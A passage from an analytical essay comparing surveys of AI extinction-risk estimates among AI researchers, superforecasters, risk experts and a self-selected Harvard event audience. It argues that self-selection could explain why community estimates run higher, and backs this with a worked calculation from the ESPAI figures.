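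Müller and Bostrom had organised or hosted those conferences, so their attendees knew who was asking. The invitation also mentioned Bostrom's forthcoming book on superintelligence. Both facts may have encouraged replies from people who found the subject important, and response rates were higher in the groups that knew Müller and Bostrom. Because the paper gives only the means for this question, readers can't tell whether the medians were as far apart.

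The medians come from the 2022 Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament. Grace and colleagues list its results for the probability that AI causes human extinction by 2100, with 95% confidence intervals.

| Group | Median | Confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Superforecasters (88 people) | 0.38% | 0.10% to 0.75% |
| Experts on nuclear and biological risks | 2% | 1.00% to 4.03% |
| AI experts | 3% | 0.49% to 10.00% |
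| General existential risk experts (15 people) | 4.75% | 1.9% to 14.0% |

(The AI, nuclear and biological experts together numbered 59.)

In this study, the existential risk experts' median was only 1.75 percentage points above the AI experts', or 1.6 times as high, and the intervals overlap so much that there may be no difference. Both groups were much further from the superforecasters, whose median was an eighth of the AI experts', so the main division was between specialists in a danger and specialists in forecasting.

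This is weaker evidence than it looks that the field and the community hardly differ, because the tournament's AI experts were a less typical group than ESPAI's respondents. They had signed up for a long exercise on threats to humanity, which would appeal most to researchers who already took such threats seriously. The question was also narrower, covering extinction but not disempowerment. If the community's higher estimates come largely from fears of disempowerment, as some of the Summit comments suggest, a question about extinction alone would hide much of the gap.

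The estimates also varied very widely, which the medians don't show. Among all the experts and superforecasters who gave an answer above zero, the middle 90% of estimates ranged from about one in a million to 37%.

### What self-selection can do

The groups with the highest estimates in these studies consist of self-selected attendees. Estimates can be very high in such a group even when few of its members work on AI risk, as they were at a public event at Harvard University in March 2026.

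The event was a talk and discussion about the book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* with its co-author Nate Soares, MIRI's president. Soares and the moderator, physicist Greg Kestin, report the results in *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event*. About 180 people came, and 89 of them completed surveys both before and after. Of those 89, half worked outside academia, in science or elsewhere, and another 15% were retired. Only ten described their knowledge of the arguments as expert.

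The Harvard audience's mean before the talk was 50.5%, well above the Summit attendees' 34.1%. Self-selection probably explains part of the gap, since the audience had chosen to spend an evening on a book whose title refers to the end of humanity. They also answered on the assumption that AI companies would proceed largely unimpeded, which probably raised their estimates further. Their higher mean is therefore weak evidence that these members of the public knew more about the danger than people who work on it full time.

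People who had heard only a little about the arguments began the evening with about the same estimates as people who had heard a lot, so familiarity with the subject doesn't explain the high estimates.

The audience also responded to the statement that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority, which other surveys had used in the same words. Before the talk, 93% agreed, compared with 70% of American voters in a 2023 poll and about 40% of Harvard undergraduates in a 2024 survey. The surveys are up to three years apart, but they suggest that people who come to an event about AI risk differ greatly even from others at the same university.

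A calculation with ESPAI's figures shows how little selection it would take to produce the gap between the field and the community. Suppose people join the community with a probability proportional to their estimate, so that someone at 40% is eight times as likely to join as someone at 5%, and that joining doesn't change anyone's mind. The average estimate among those who join would be:

(mean² + standard deviation²) ÷ mean = (16.2² + 23²) ÷ 16.2 = 49%

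That is 15 points above the Summit's average and almost the same as the Harvard audience's (calculated here). A much weaker rule about who joins would be enough to match the Summit's average. If everyone with an estimate of 10% or more were equally likely to join and nobody else joined, the newcomers would average around 30%, like the high-estimate minority they came from.

The most plausible form of the claim about the upper tail is that the community's estimates may be higher than the field's because it recruits people like those in the field's upper tail. The calculation shows only that this selection could produce the whole gap, even if members learned nothing from the community. Years of hearing the community's arguments may also raise their estimates.

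The Harvard event offers a small example of that too. After about an hour of talk and discussion, the audience's mean estimate had risen from 50.5% to 56.9%. Those who had known little about the subject raised their estimates by 12 points on average, and none lowered them. Of the ten self-described experts, two lowered their estimates and none raised them. The poll was anonymous, but some people may have given higher answers because the speaker plainly hoped for them.
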